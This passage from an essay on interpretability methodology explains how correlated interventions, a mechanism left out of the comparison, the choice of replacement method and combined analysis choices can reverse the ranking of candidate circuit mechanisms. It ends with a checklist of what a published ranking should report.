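Suppose the 200 interventions are 20 distinct ones, each run ten times. A deterministic network gives the same result every time, so the repeats add no evidence. A score that counts all 200 puts A ahead by 57 bits, while one that correctly counts only 20 puts C ahead by 21 bits. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about test questions that come in groups. If the answers within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation.

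Partial repetition is more common, for example when ten prompts share a template. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 200 interventions count as about 36 independent ones, and C leads by 14 bits. C leads only when the correlation is above about 0.21. Reporting the number of interventions but not the number of templates can therefore hide that C should have won.

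#### A missing mechanism

Suppose a third mechanism, D, predicts 99% of the results but takes 20 bits more to state than A. If nobody thinks of D, A's posterior probability after 200 interventions is practically 100%. If D is included, it leads A by 21.1 bits, and A's probability falls to about 1 in 2.3 million. The odds between A and C are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them that D is missing.

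In *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the right model is missing from a comparison, using seven models of how neurons connect in a small region of the mouse brain. They simulated a complete wiring diagram from each model, and their Bayesian method identified the right model every time. They then removed the right model from the list. The probability settled on one or two models that resembled the missing one, rather than spreading evenly over the remaining six. Almost all the models that ended with zero probability were the ones least like it. When the list is incomplete, the rejection of poor candidates may therefore be more trustworthy than the choice of winner.

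*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends building a larger model that contains both candidates as special cases, instead of calculating the odds between them. For the invented network, A could produce some share of the output in this model and C the rest. The model would then cover a network that runs both mechanisms in parallel, which is a real possibility given the parallel copies in *The Clock and the Pizza*, but it would not cover D if D is a different algorithm.

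#### The replacement method

So far the researchers have replaced activations with values from other inputs. Suppose they set the activations to zero instead, and C predicts 90% of the results while A predicts 70%. With each mechanism's confidence adjusted to its new success rate, every intervention favours C by 0.412 bits. More interventions would only widen the disagreement between the two methods. Geng and colleagues found that the ranking of real circuits can also reverse in this way.

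Combining the two kinds of intervention would conceal the conflict. With 100 of each, their evidence almost cancels out, and C leads by 27.7 bits, close to its initial lead of 30. A reader would mistake this for a lack of evidence, although there are more than 40 bits in each direction. Researchers should therefore report the two methods separately.

### When several choices change together

Testing choices one at a time can make a ranking look safer than it is. With a shared error rate of 20%, A leads by 30 bits after 200 interventions. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten, it leads by 15.8 bits. With both, it leads by only 1.6 bits, or odds of 3 to 1.

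*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested combinations of seven choices, including the replacement method, the discovery method and the measure of fit, on indirect object identification in GPT-2. All the options came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and its location in the network. Two combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, while the next most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers.

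Fixing the measure of fit, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, the claims differed 27.1% of the time. Reasonable researchers can therefore contradict one another about a heavily studied behaviour, even when they use the same software. The figures come from one model and one task, so they do not show how often other rankings would change.

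### What a published ranking should report

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They found no separate section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined. Two people who assessed 30 papers also found none, but they read only the abstracts, so this larger audit is weak evidence about the full texts.

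Better reporting would have exposed most of the reversals above, but it cannot supply a mechanism that nobody has thought of. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. With that limit in mind, a published ranking should report:

- The candidates, including a simple baseline, and how the researchers chose them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises readers to treat a short list of candidates as an assumption, not a finding.
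- The data, including the mix of inputs, the replacement method and the number of distinct interventions.
- The error model, including each candidate's stated confidence and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results.
- The code or prior, with the bits for length and the bits for fit in separate columns so that readers can substitute their own prior.
- The uncertainty, including how often each candidate wins in bootstrap samples. For circuits, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively suggest at least 100 samples and an average overlap above 80% before calling a circuit stable. The average in their own experiments was 56%.
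- The changes that reverse the order, and how large they have to be. For A's lead after 200 interventions, these are a length advantage of more than 87 bits for C, a correlation above 0.21 within groups of ten, and a switch to setting activations to zero.
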